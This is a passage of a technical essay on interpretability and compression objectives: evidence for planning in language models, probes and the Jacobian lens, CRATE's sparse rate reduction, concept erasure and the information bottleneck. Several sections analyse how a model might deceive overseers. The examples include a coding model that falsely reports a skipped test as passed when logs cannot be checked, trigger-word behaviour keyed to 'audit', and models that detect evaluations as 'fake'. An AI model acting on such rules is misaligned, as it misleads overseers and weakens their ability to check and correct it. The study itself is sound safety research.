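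### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets allow a longer test, because a good second line has to lead up to its last word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a kind of transcoder, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline after the first line, before the model had written any of the second line.

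When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The same kind of edit at other tokens had no effect.

Injecting a planned-word feature shows what the model can do with it, but not how often the model uses such features without intervention. The researchers found these features in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether their tool had missed them in the rest or the model had not planned. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it.

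They therefore tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a simpler intervention. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged the activations at the ends of lines in each family. They took the difference between the averages, scaled it up and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after steering towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

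Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had each model complete what was left. Even without the intervention, every model recovered the original rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen reach a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The intermediate words also changed, but not in a way that clearly helped set up the new rhyme. With the last word removed, a steered model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original second line as after the altered one. They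 count this as forward planning with little backward planning.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Recovering a rhyme more often than chance doesn't require a planned rhyme, because a first line about the night may lead to a second line whose topic and vocabulary favour "light". Hanna and Ameisen compare two lead-ins under the same steering, which is a harder test to pass. It is also unclear what the features at the end of the first line represent. In the mechanism they traced, the model begins the second line with little planning, and attention retrieves the sound of the first line's last word only near the end of the second. Until then, the features could be a record of that sound for later use, in which case they influence the rhyme without representing a future step.

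### Information that a network holds without using it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish between the information that can be read at a token and the information the model uses there. They trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from activations in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did clearly better than probes at the next token. In Gemma-3, the biggest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses from word frequency.

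Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the best layer, this made the second line use the other rhyme in 63 per cent of samples. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it had almost no effect at any layer, although replacing the activation at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models represent the coming rhyme at the newline, but their output depends on the activation at the earlier word.

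The 63 per cent figure comes from 100 samples over only five pairs of prompts, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent. The experiment also measures only the final rhyme, so it cannot show whether Gemma-3-27B adjusts its earlier words to lead up to that rhyme. It does establish that a successful probe is weak evidence that a represented goal or future step has any effect on what the network does.

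More capable models may differ from these. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ it uses the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

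Here h_ℓ is the vector at one token in layer ℓ, and h_final is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ changes h_final, and the average is over tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to score words, gives a ranked list of words. Each word also has its own direction in the space of h_ℓ, so one can swap the amounts of h_ℓ along two words' directions without changing the rest of the vector.

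After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The swap also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", which suits "light", so the example meets the stricter definition of a plan.

The couplet is still a single example, and the success rates Gurnee and colleagues report are for a different task. They used 50 factual prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the unstated "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results show that the models use intermediate concepts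 they never put into words, but they do not measure how often or how far ahead the models plan.

### The parts of a deceptive strategy

A deceptive strategy is a policy of causing false beliefs in an overseer because doing so serves a goal the network pursues. In its full form, it combines a model of what the overseer believes, a cue about the situation, and a rule that links them to an action. Suppose a coding model pursues the goal of having its work accepted and has skipped a test. Its rule is to claim that the test passed if the overseer would believe this and cannot check the logs, and otherwise to admit that the test did not run.

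b and c vary with the conversation, so the network has to compute them in its activations. The rule doesn't change, so it can stay in the weights, like the 20 degrees in the heater. The activations therefore don't need to represent an intention to deceive. b and c are also useful for honest work, since a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes.

The definition excludes some cases that resemble deception. A model that writes a villain's lie for a novel may represent the lie, the victim's beliefs and the villain's motive in detail, but it does not mislead its overseers. A model that gives a wrong answer by mistake causes a false belief, but not because the belief serves a goal.

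A harder case is a network that writes sound code when the prompt contains the word "audit" and faulty code otherwise. It has a cue and a rule but no model of anyone's beliefs, yet auditors still get a false impression. Similarly, birds avoid a harmless hoverfly because it looks like a wasp, although the fly does not represent what birds believe. Whether the network has a deceptive strategy depends on the word "because" in the definition. It has one if training kept the rule because it fooled auditors and the rule serves a goal the network pursues, but not if someone planted the rule as an experiment and it serves no such goal.

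To distinguish this network from one with the full strategy, we can hold the cue fixed and change what the overseer knows. Suppose the prompt still contains "audit" but adds that the auditors have already seen the faulty code. A network that tracks the overseer's beliefs may behave differently, because hiding the faults no longer works, while the trigger-word network will behave as before.

There is some evidence of the cue in real models. Gurnee and colleagues report that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety evaluations, and that removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour. So the models' apparent recognition of a test affected their behaviour. But the models may simply have learned to respond differently to fictional scenarios, so this does not establish that they represented the evaluators' beliefs or behaved well in order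 to mislead them.

A single lie of this sort needs no plan. To keep up a deception for days, the model might need to represent future steps, such as a later question it has to prepare for. But a fixed rule could also sustain the deception by producing a suitable answer in each situation, just as the heater keeps a room warm all winter without representing the future.

### Four strengths of "constrain"

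The statement that compression constrains a network's goals can mean several things, and different evidence would count against each of them.

| Strength | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes impossible | No choice of weights gives this architecture the goal | A single choice of weights that does |
| Makes costly | Every network with the goal scores worse on a stated measure than the best network without it | A network with the goal that scores equally well |
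| Makes unlikely | A stated training procedure rarely produces the goal | Repeated training runs that often produce it |
| Makes visible | A stated method finds the goal when it is present and seldom reports it when it is absent | Networks with the goal that the method misses, or frequent false alarms |

If a goal is impossible for an architecture, training will never produce it. Otherwise, one of the four can hold without another. For instance, the claim that small language models cannot plan is false if it means that planning is impossible for them. In the simple case of choosing between "a" and "an", the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed to choose "an", but they contained features for the planned noun, and strengthening those features often corrected the choice.

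Hanna and Ameisen suggest instead that planning is hard to learn, because a model has to learn how to prepare for a future word in each kind of context. It may do so only after it has used up simpler ways of reducing its loss. If they are right, planning is unlikely in a small model and more likely in a large one. Planning could also be unlikely under one training method and common under another, even with the same architecture. Ordinary language-model training supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted a wrong one, so poor preparation does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own outputs and has to continue from its own mistakes.

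In the maze, a network that always sought the cheese would have earned nearly the same reward in training as one that headed for the top right until the cheese was close. The reward penalized neither tendency, so it could not determine which one training would produce. The actual network acquired some of both.

Whether a representation is visible depends on the method of inspection. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue passages whose lines had a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have used the line width, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The lens finds only directions tied to single words in the model's vocabulary, and another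 tool might have found the count in both tasks. Dennett drew a similar distinction between the information a system's own parts can use and the "trace" a programmer adds to follow what a program is doing.

All four strengths lead to different conclusions even for a single CRATE layer. The simple sparse-coding step from the earlier example subtracts 0.1 from every entry. If the entry of a token's vector that indicates whether the overseer can check the logs starts at 0.05, the step sets it to zero. With these weights, later layers therefore cannot get that information from that entry.

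With different weights in the earlier layers, the entry could arrive as 0.5 and leave as 0.4, so the architecture does not rule out the cue. If nothing else changes, the extra nonzero entry adds λ to the layer objective. The training loss has no such penalty, so training will tend to strengthen the cue if it improves the network's predictions. Inspectors will see only the number 0.4 until they work out what the entry stands for, after which they can read the cue directly.

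## Whether the layer objective depends on what is encoded

In the example of the overseer's logs, the extra nonzero entry adds λ to the layer objective's penalty, whatever the entry represents. If the rest of sparse rate reduction also doesn't depend on what is encoded, we can learn little about which goals or cues a network encodes from knowing that its layers increase sparse rate reduction, though at least one reader of the CRATE papers hoped to learn much more.

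### From a known objective to a known goal

By early January 2024, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?*, had set out this hope. Its author argues that if the longer CRATE paper is correct, training produces a mesa-optimiser, meaning a network that itself runs an optimisation process, and that researchers know what quantity this process optimises. The network's behaviour could then be "reasoned about mathematically", which might make proofs of safety possible. The author offers this argument tentatively, says they lack the expertise to assess the paper fully, and asks others to check it.

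"Optimise" has two meanings in this argument. A CRATE layer takes a step that should increase the sparse rate reduction of vectors inside the network. The goal a network pursues, however, is usually an outcome outside it, such as getting work accepted. The usual worry about mesa-optimisers concerns these external goals, because training may produce a network that pursues something its trainers did not want. The sparse rate reduction formula does not determine which outcome the network's outputs promote.

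A small change to a network shows the gap. Suppose a CRATE model has skipped a software test and has to report on it. A linear function, the readout, turns the model's final token representation into scores for two replies, "the test passed" and "the test did not run". If someone swaps the two rows of weights in the readout, the model gives the opposite reply to every prompt. But the token representations are exactly as before, so the sparse rate reduction at every layer is also the same. One version tells the truth and the other makes a false claim, and the layer objective cannot distinguish them. (In a longer exchange the representations would diverge, because a language model takes its own words as input.)

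The best reply is that the argument needs only the claim that well-understood layers make the whole network easier to analyse, not that sparse rate reduction is the network's goal. A network's output depends on its input, its layer formula and its weights. If the formula is simple enough, one might prove that, for a particular set of subspaces and a particular dictionary, no input can push a certain entry above a certain size. Several such results might together give a guarantee about the outputs. This analysis would detect the swapped readout because it would include the readout's weights.

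This version of the argument still holds, but it now depends on the learned weights as much as on the objective. Researchers who have an ordinary transformer's weights also know its exact formula, so CRATE's advantage is one of degree. Its attention heads are simpler, and each part has an intended role. Yu and colleagues call a network a white box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood". A network can meet that standard even if nobody knows what its weights represent. In slides about their study, Hu and colleagues say the free output matrix W came "at the expense of interpretability". One commenter on the LessWrong post thought a good test would need a model with at least 7 billion parameters, whereas the largest CRATE language models were about the size of GPT-2.

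### Why the score leaves out meaning

Swapping the readout changes what the network does with its representations. A separate argument concerns what the representations themselves stand for. An objective is content-agnostic if its value does not depend on what the encoded variables stand for. The argument that sparse rate reduction is content-agnostic runs as follows:

1. For a given codebook and settings, sparse rate reduction depends on the token representations only through the matrix ZZᵀ and the number of nonzero entries.
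2. Anyone can calculate both from the numbers alone, without knowing what any direction stands for.
3. Content could otherwise enter only through the codebook, and the codebook gets its content from the training data and the training loss.
4. Therefore, two meanings that produce the same ZZᵀ and the same number of nonzero entries, with the same codebook, receive the same score.

The formulas support the opening premise. R contains ZZᵀ directly, and Rᶜ contains the part of ZZᵀ that falls within each subspace, so both can be calculated without knowing what the entries of Z mean. The same is true of the count of nonzero entries and of the sum of absolute values that the designers replace it with.

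Rotating a token and its subspace together doesn't change R or Rᶜ, because rotation preserves lengths, angles and volumes. Yu and colleagues call such properties intrinsic, and properties that depend on the axes extrinsic. Sparsity is extrinsic. For example, rotating a token at (1, 0) by 45 degrees moves it to about (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero entries instead of one.

The objective therefore favours the axes over other directions, but it does not depend on what each axis represents. If coordinate 5 signals French text and coordinate 9 signals a safety test, swapping the two coordinates in every token and in the subspaces changes neither the rates nor the number of nonzero entries.

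The layer's calculation also has this symmetry. If one reorders the coordinates of the token embeddings and changes every weight in the network to match, including the readout, each layer computes the same vectors in the new order and the network gives the same outputs.

ZZᵀ is a sum with one term per token, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. Giving each word's vector to a different word in the same text would not change the average score over the texts, and neither would exchanging all the vectors of an English text with those of a French text. So the score does not even measure whether the "French" entry is active on French text.

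In practice, the training loss, not the layer objective, ties the entry to French, because a network with scrambled vectors would predict badly. Consistency, the requirement that a decoder can recover the original data, would also tie the vectors to the input, but the formula for sparse rate reduction does not include it.

Rᶜ is calculated with a learned codebook, so it depends to some extent on what the codebook represents. If one learned subspace represents grammatical number, then Rᶜ partly measures how many bits it takes to store each token's grammatical number. But backpropagation arrived at that subspace because it lowered the training loss. If a subspace for recognising safety tests had lowered the loss more, the same formula would have measured how many bits it takes to store the signs of a test.

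Information theory has measured information without its meaning since the 1948 paper that founded the field, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. In it, Claude Shannon noted that messages often have meaning but treated this as irrelevant to the engineering problem, where the important fact was that each message is selected from a set of possible messages. A false message therefore takes no more capacity to send than a true one of the same probability. Coding rates, which come from this theory, also leave out meaning.

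Yu and colleagues make a related remark about "a certain agnosticism" towards the task and the loss, but their claim is about the form that representations take, not about goals. Even if that claim were false for some tasks, the formula would still not depend on what is encoded.

### The score of a single flag

To see what the objective does depend on, suppose a network uses one direction as a flag, with an entry of 1 on 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Each token has 768 dimensions (d), each subspace has 64 (p), and ε² is 0.5. The direction lies inside one subspace and has no other use. The other entries of the flagged tokens average zero, so the flag is uncorrelated with everything else. One can then calculate the flag's effect on each coding rate separately from the rest.

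With n tokens, the flag contributes 0.01n to ZZᵀ. Multiplying this by α, which is 768/(0.5n), gives 15.36. Multiplying it by β, which is 64/(0.5n), gives 1.28. So:

Increase in R = ½ log₂(1 + 15.36) ≈ 2.02 bits per token

Increase in Rᶜ = ½ log₂(1 + 1.28) ≈ 0.59 bits per token

The objective subtracts the extra 0.59 bits per token needed to store the flag with the codebook. But R rises by more, so the objective increases by about 1.4 bits before the sparsity penalty. It increases because the flag spreads the tokens into an unused direction and α is 12 times as large as β. However large or frequent the flag becomes, this gain stays below ½ log₂ 12, or about 1.79 bits.

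This calculation uses the flag's size and frequency, the precision and the two dimensions. The result is the same whether the flag means "this text is French" or "I am being tested".

The sparsity penalty then charges λ for each flagged token. In the formula as Yu and colleagues write it, the penalty adds up over all the tokens of an input, whereas the coding rates are per token. The balance therefore depends on the length of the input. For a text of 1,000 tokens, with λ at its default of 0.1, the flag has the following effects:

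| Flagged tokens | Increase in R | Increase in Rᶜ | Gain before penalty | Sparsity penalty | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.1 | +0.48 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 1 | +0.42 |
| 100 | 3.64 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 10 | −8.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.29 | 3.51 | 1.79 | 100 | −98.21 |

The gain levels off as more tokens carry the flag, while the penalty keeps growing. The objective therefore favours a flag on a few tokens and strongly disfavours one on every token. This holds when the penalty is summed over the tokens. Averaging it instead makes the change in score positive in all four rows. Under either convention, the score does not depend on what the flag means.

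### When different contents have different statistics

The main objection is that the argument compares two meanings with the same statistics, which real contents rarely have. French text comes in long stretches and contains French words. Safety tests occur at a different rate and have different signs. If the objective depends on such patterns, it depends indirectly on content and might favour a flag for French but disfavour one for tests.

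The scores will usually differ, as the objection says. This constrains content only to the extent that a meaning fixes its own statistics, and often it leaves a lot of freedom. A network could mark a text as a test on all 1,000 of its tokens, which lowers the score by about 98. It could also mark only 10 tokens and let attention retrieve the information at later tokens as needed, which raises the score by 0.42. The network has the same two options for marking a text as French.

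Trained networks sometimes keep information at a few tokens. In Ma and Rui's rhyming experiments, the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models depended on the activation at the last word of the first line when they chose a rhyme for the second.

The objective also depends on how a flag is distributed across texts, because Yu and colleagues define it for one input at a time and then average over inputs. Suppose every text has 1,000 tokens and a flag is active on 1 per cent of tokens overall. If every text has 10 flagged tokens, the average gain before the penalty is 1.42 bits. If instead 1 in 100 texts has the flag on every token, the average gain is about 0.02 bits. The average penalty is 1 in both cases, so the evenly spread flag raises the objective by 0.42 and the concentrated flag lowers it by 0.98.

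A document's language and whether it is a test are both properties of the whole text. The obvious way to encode either property is to mark every token, and the layer objective penalises this equally for both.

A flag's meaning has a stronger influence on its correlations with other directions. Suppose another direction in the same subspace already has an entry of 1 on the same 10 tokens. Adding the flag then raises R by about 0.48 bits and Rᶜ by about 0.32. The gain is 0.16 bits, well below the penalty of 1, instead of 1.42. Sparse rate reduction therefore disfavours a flag that repeats what another direction encodes.

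A flag's meaning affects which features it occurs with, but there is no reason to expect this effect to favour harmless content. A flag for French may largely repeat information already present in features for French words. A flag for "this is a test", a conclusion that a model might draw from several weak hints, may correlate less with any single feature than the French flag does. In that case the objective would favour the test flag.

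So the objection establishes a penalty for certain patterns, such as flags that are active on most tokens of a text or that duplicate other features. This penalty would count against a deceptive strategy only if every workable encoding of the cues the strategy needs had a penalized pattern, and if training gave weight to the penalty. The ordinary training loss contains no such penalty, and in the experiments of Hu and colleagues the combined objective got worse as training went on.

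### Objectives that name a variable

A compression objective can depend on content if it includes a variable that describes that content. The objective of ReduNet, CRATE's predecessor, uses class labels this way. Its version of Rᶜ adds up the storage needed for each labelled group, so changing the labels can change the score even when the vectors stay the same.

Yu and colleagues, who designed CRATE, wanted a measure of good representations that does not refer to any particular task. They contrast their approach with the information bottleneck, an older framework in which a good representation keeps information about a chosen target, such as a class label, and discards other information about the input. They argue that the information bottleneck suits a network built for one task, but that networks are now trained once and then adapted to many tasks.

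Other researchers want an objective that singles out one variable so they can remove it. Concept erasure changes a network's representations to remove information about a chosen concept while keeping as much other information as possible. An organisation might use it to stop a system that screens job applications from relying on gender.

*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) presents KRaM, an erasure method that uses the same coding rate as CRATE. For a concept with distinct categories, KRaM takes the table of similarities between every pair of vectors, sets the entries for pairs with different labels to zero, and calculates the coding rate from the filtered table. A small network learns to transform the vectors to maximize this rate, which pushes vectors with the same label apart.

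Four vectors of length 1, two along each of two axes, have an ordinary coding rate R of 4 bits when α is 7.5. If both vectors on one axis come from tests and both on the other come from normal use, the filtered rate is also 4 bits. If each axis instead has one vector from a test and one from normal use, the filtered rate rises to about 6.17 bits. KRaM favours this arrangement, in which a vector's label cannot be inferred from its position. R is 4 bits in both cases because it does not use the labels.

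Maximising the filtered rate is not enough, because the vectors can spread out while the two groups remain separable by a curved boundary. Pushing all the vectors together would hide the concept but also destroy other information. KRaM therefore penalises any change in the ordinary coding rate. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes KRaM as combining two features, one that drives the erasure and one that preserves the overall rate. Only the erasure part requires information about the concept.

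*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses mutual information to show how much other information erasing a concept must destroy. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. Erasure is perfect when the new representation and the concept have zero mutual information. The new representation can then keep at most H(X | C) bits about the original representation X, where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once one knows the concept C.

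The paper assumes that the original representation fully determines the concept. The unavoidable loss is then the entropy of the concept, which is only about 0.08 bits per example for a yes-or-no concept that is true 1 per cent of the time. Removing a rare cue could therefore lose very little information in principle, although this lower bound is not attainable for all data.

Existing methods for erasing a concept from a network's representations can fail to remove it completely. Methods that stop every linear classifier from finding a concept can leave it available to a nonlinear one. KRaM aims to stop nonlinear classifiers too, but it has no theoretical guarantee of perfect erasure. It also needs someone to choose the concept and label examples of it.

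An objective can even name the goal. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At the start of each episode, the agent received a goal, such as the location of the reward. Training maximised the following quantity, with μ standing for the price of each bit:

expected reward − μ I(A; G | S)

The last term is the mutual information between the agent's action A and its goal G, given the state S of its surroundings. It is zero if the agent would act the same way whatever its goal. This term is hard to calculate, so the agent first turns the goal into a code, and training instead penalises the information about the goal in that code. The action depends on the goal only through the code, so it cannot contain more information about the goal than the code does.

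Goyal and colleagues mention a T-shaped maze in which the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at one end of the top. On the way up, the same action is right for both ends, so the agent needs to know the goal only at the junction. Suppose that the two ends are equally likely and that reaching the correct one earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.25 per bit of goal information used, the best policy turns the right way about 94 per cent of the time. At 0.5 per bit this falls to 80 per cent, and at 1 per bit to 67 per cent. It never falls to 50 per cent, the rate for a policy that ignores the goal, because relying on the goal slightly always adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

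The penalty also changed how agents behaved in larger environments. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to find an object in a grid of nine rooms, each 3 × 3 squares, then tested them with larger rooms.

| Agent | Success with 5 × 5 rooms (per cent) | Success with 8 × 8 rooms (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that receives a goal | 56 | 36 |
| InfoBot design with no penalty | 44 | 24 |
| InfoBot with the penalty | 81 | 61 |

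The version without the penalty did worst, so the design alone cannot explain the improvement. The successful agents learned to stay near the middle of each room and go straight from doorway to doorway, a habit that works for many goals.

This kind of penalty could also make an agent harder to oversee, because it lowers I(A; G | S), the amount that an observer who sees the situation and the action can learn about the goal. Goyal and colleagues note that Strouse and colleagues used the same objective in 2018 to study how agents share information with one another or hide it.

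InfoBot's penalty works because the goal is an input that changes from episode to episode. The penalty would be zero for a goal fixed in the weights, like the heater's 20 degrees, however persistently the agent pursued it. Concept erasure also needs the concept to vary between examples. Developers could collect labelled examples of tests and of normal use, then penalise a network for encoding the difference, but they could not do this for a goal that is the same in every example.

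## Whether information useful for prediction survives compression

Concept erasure and InfoBot both penalise information about a chosen variable, whereas ordinary language-model training rewards information about the next token. If information about what a writer wants helps a network predict the writer's next word, training favours keeping that information even if the network's layers compress.

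The survival thesis generalises this idea. Let X be the input, such as the text so far, Y the target, such as the next token, and Z the representation that a network computes from X. The thesis combines these claims:

1. Usefulness: facts about an agent's goals, beliefs or plans often improve predictions of Y.
2. Retention: a network that learns to predict Y keeps those facts in Z.
3. Selectivity: when the network compresses, it discards only information that does not improve its predictions.

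The case for usefulness is strong, and experiments on small networks support retention. Selectivity holds only for a compressor with room for everything useful.

### How a compressor decides what to discard

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, lets you recover the original exactly. Lossy compression saves more space by permanently discarding part of the original. A JPEG image, for instance, leaves out colour variations that people rarely notice.

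To decide what to leave out, one needs a distortion measure, d(x, x̂), which gives the cost of getting back x̂ when the original was x. Rate-distortion theory, another part of Shannon's work, then gives the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion below a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average d(X, X̂) ≤ D

The theory takes as given a distortion function d that specifies which features to preserve, as *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) points out. A common choice is squared error, (x − x̂)². Another is the loss on some later task, an approach that *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) calls task-oriented compression, but one rarely knows every future task in advance. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) addresses this by covering all tasks whose answers stay the same under chosen changes, such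 as cropping an image or altering its brightness. Much of what a human viewer would see is unnecessary for such tasks.

In the ideal case, compression preserves all the information useful for prediction. A sufficient statistic for Y is a summary of X that predicts Y as well as X does, and a minimal one keeps only the information needed for that prediction. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and wants to forecast the eleventh toss. The number of heads is sufficient, because knowing the order of the tosses wouldn't improve the forecast. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts, so the summary takes at most 3.46 bits instead of 10.

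According to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic, so a compressor has to trade accuracy against size. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed in *The information bottleneck method*, makes this trade explicit. It chooses Z to minimise:

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

The first term penalizes each bit of information that Z keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit that helps predict the target Y, with weight β. When β is close to zero, the best Z contains no information about the input. As β grows, Z keeps more of the information relevant to Y.

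Nobody has to choose a distortion measure here, because it follows from the joint statistics of X and Y. *How many clusters?* identifies it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y))

In this formula, p is the best forecast of Y from the full input, and q is the best forecast from the representation. The divergence is the increase in expected cross-entropy loss, in bits, from using q instead of p, so the bottleneck penalizes the same errors as language-model training.

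The language-model loss has no term like I(X; Z), so it does not reward the network for discarding information. A network might still discard information because its capacity is limited or because of the way training changes its weights.

### The dispute over a compression phase

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed analysing each layer of a network by its mutual information with the input and with the target. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured these quantities in small networks. They reported that the layers gained information about the target during a fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a longer compression phase. They argued that this compression explains why networks generalise well. If they are right, networks would discard irrelevant information even when no term in the loss function rewards doing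 so.

Their networks used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which has no upper limit. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the compression phase vanished from every layer except the last, which used a sigmoid, a function that also flattens out at both ends. In the ReLU layers, the measured information about the input appeared to rise throughout training.

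For example, suppose a single unit receives one of eight equally likely inputs (−3.5, −2.5 and so on up to 3.5), multiplies it by a weight, and applies tanh or ReLU. We estimate the information in its output by sorting the outputs into bins of width 0.5.

| Function | Estimate with weight 0.2 (bits) | Estimate with weight 2 (bits) | Actual information at either weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.81 | 1 | 3 |
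| ReLU | 0.81 | 2 | 2 |

As the weight grows, the tanh outputs crowd towards −1 and 1 and fall into fewer bins, while the ReLU outputs spread out into more. The estimate therefore drops for tanh and rises for ReLU, although the actual information stays the same in both. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describe a more general result by Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues that, in a network without randomness, estimates based on bins can track how tightly the activations cluster and need not reflect a real loss of information.

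Several replies defended the narrower claim that some networks compress. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used estimators that adapt to the range of the activations and found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't flatten out. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task. But *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with a limited set of activation values, cites a study of infinitely wide networks that found no compression phase. A survey, *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), concludes that the objections rule out a universal compression phase but not compression itself.

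The dispute is unresolved. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier measurements as too unreliable to show even whether a compression phase exists. In binary networks, where reliable estimates are possible, it finds that more compression does not necessarily mean better generalisation.

The claim that useful information survives does not depend on whether networks compress, since a network that does not compress is even less likely to lose it. The claim that compression selectively removes irrelevant information depends more on whether networks compress, and the original experiments already provided evidence against it. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) reports that when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on less data, they concluded that the networks lost important information during the compression phase.

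*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) claims to prove that rate reduction, the objective of CRATE's relative ReduNet, is a special and suboptimal case of an extended information bottleneck in which β goes to infinity. ReduNet's class labels serve as the bottleneck's target, but CRATE's layer objective has no target.

### Why an agent's aims improve a forecast

People write text and play games for reasons, and those reasons affect what they do next. Suppose a walker is equally likely to be heading for a café to the east or a library to the north, and nine steps in ten go towards the destination. The first step is equally likely to go either way, so an observer has one bit of uncertainty about it. After two steps east, the probability that the walker is heading for the café is 98.8 per cent, the next step goes east with a probability of 89 per cent, and the uncertainty about that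 step is 0.50 bits. Someone who knew the destination would still have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next step.

Inferring a goal from actions in this way is called Bayesian inverse planning. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) extends the method to agents who also speak and finds that it gives a plausible account of how people infer goals.

The number of steps east minus the number of steps north is a sufficient statistic for predicting the walker, so a network does not need a separate variable for the destination. A probe could read the likely destination from this difference, and the network would then represent the walker's goal without pursuing it.

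Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models similarly sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these representations influence what the models write. He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article lists ten propositions by a single author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, including propositions that contradict each other.

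Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but its activations encoded which type of author's beliefs it was reproducing.

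Andreas's survey of earlier work includes a recurrent network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units predicted whether a film review was positive with 92 per cent accuracy, although the network was trained without ratings. Setting this unit to a high or low value changed the sentiment of the text the network wrote. In another study, the share of truthful answers to misleading questions rose from about 38 to 58 per cent when the prompt described an author who wanted to answer truthfully. Andreas stresses that these experiments found limited representations of belief and intention that help with specific tasks, not general-purpose ones.

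Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models with 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of 16 million human chess games. The records left out the players' ratings, but a probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. Some of the signal is therefore easy to read from the moves alone, but training made the probe much more accurate.

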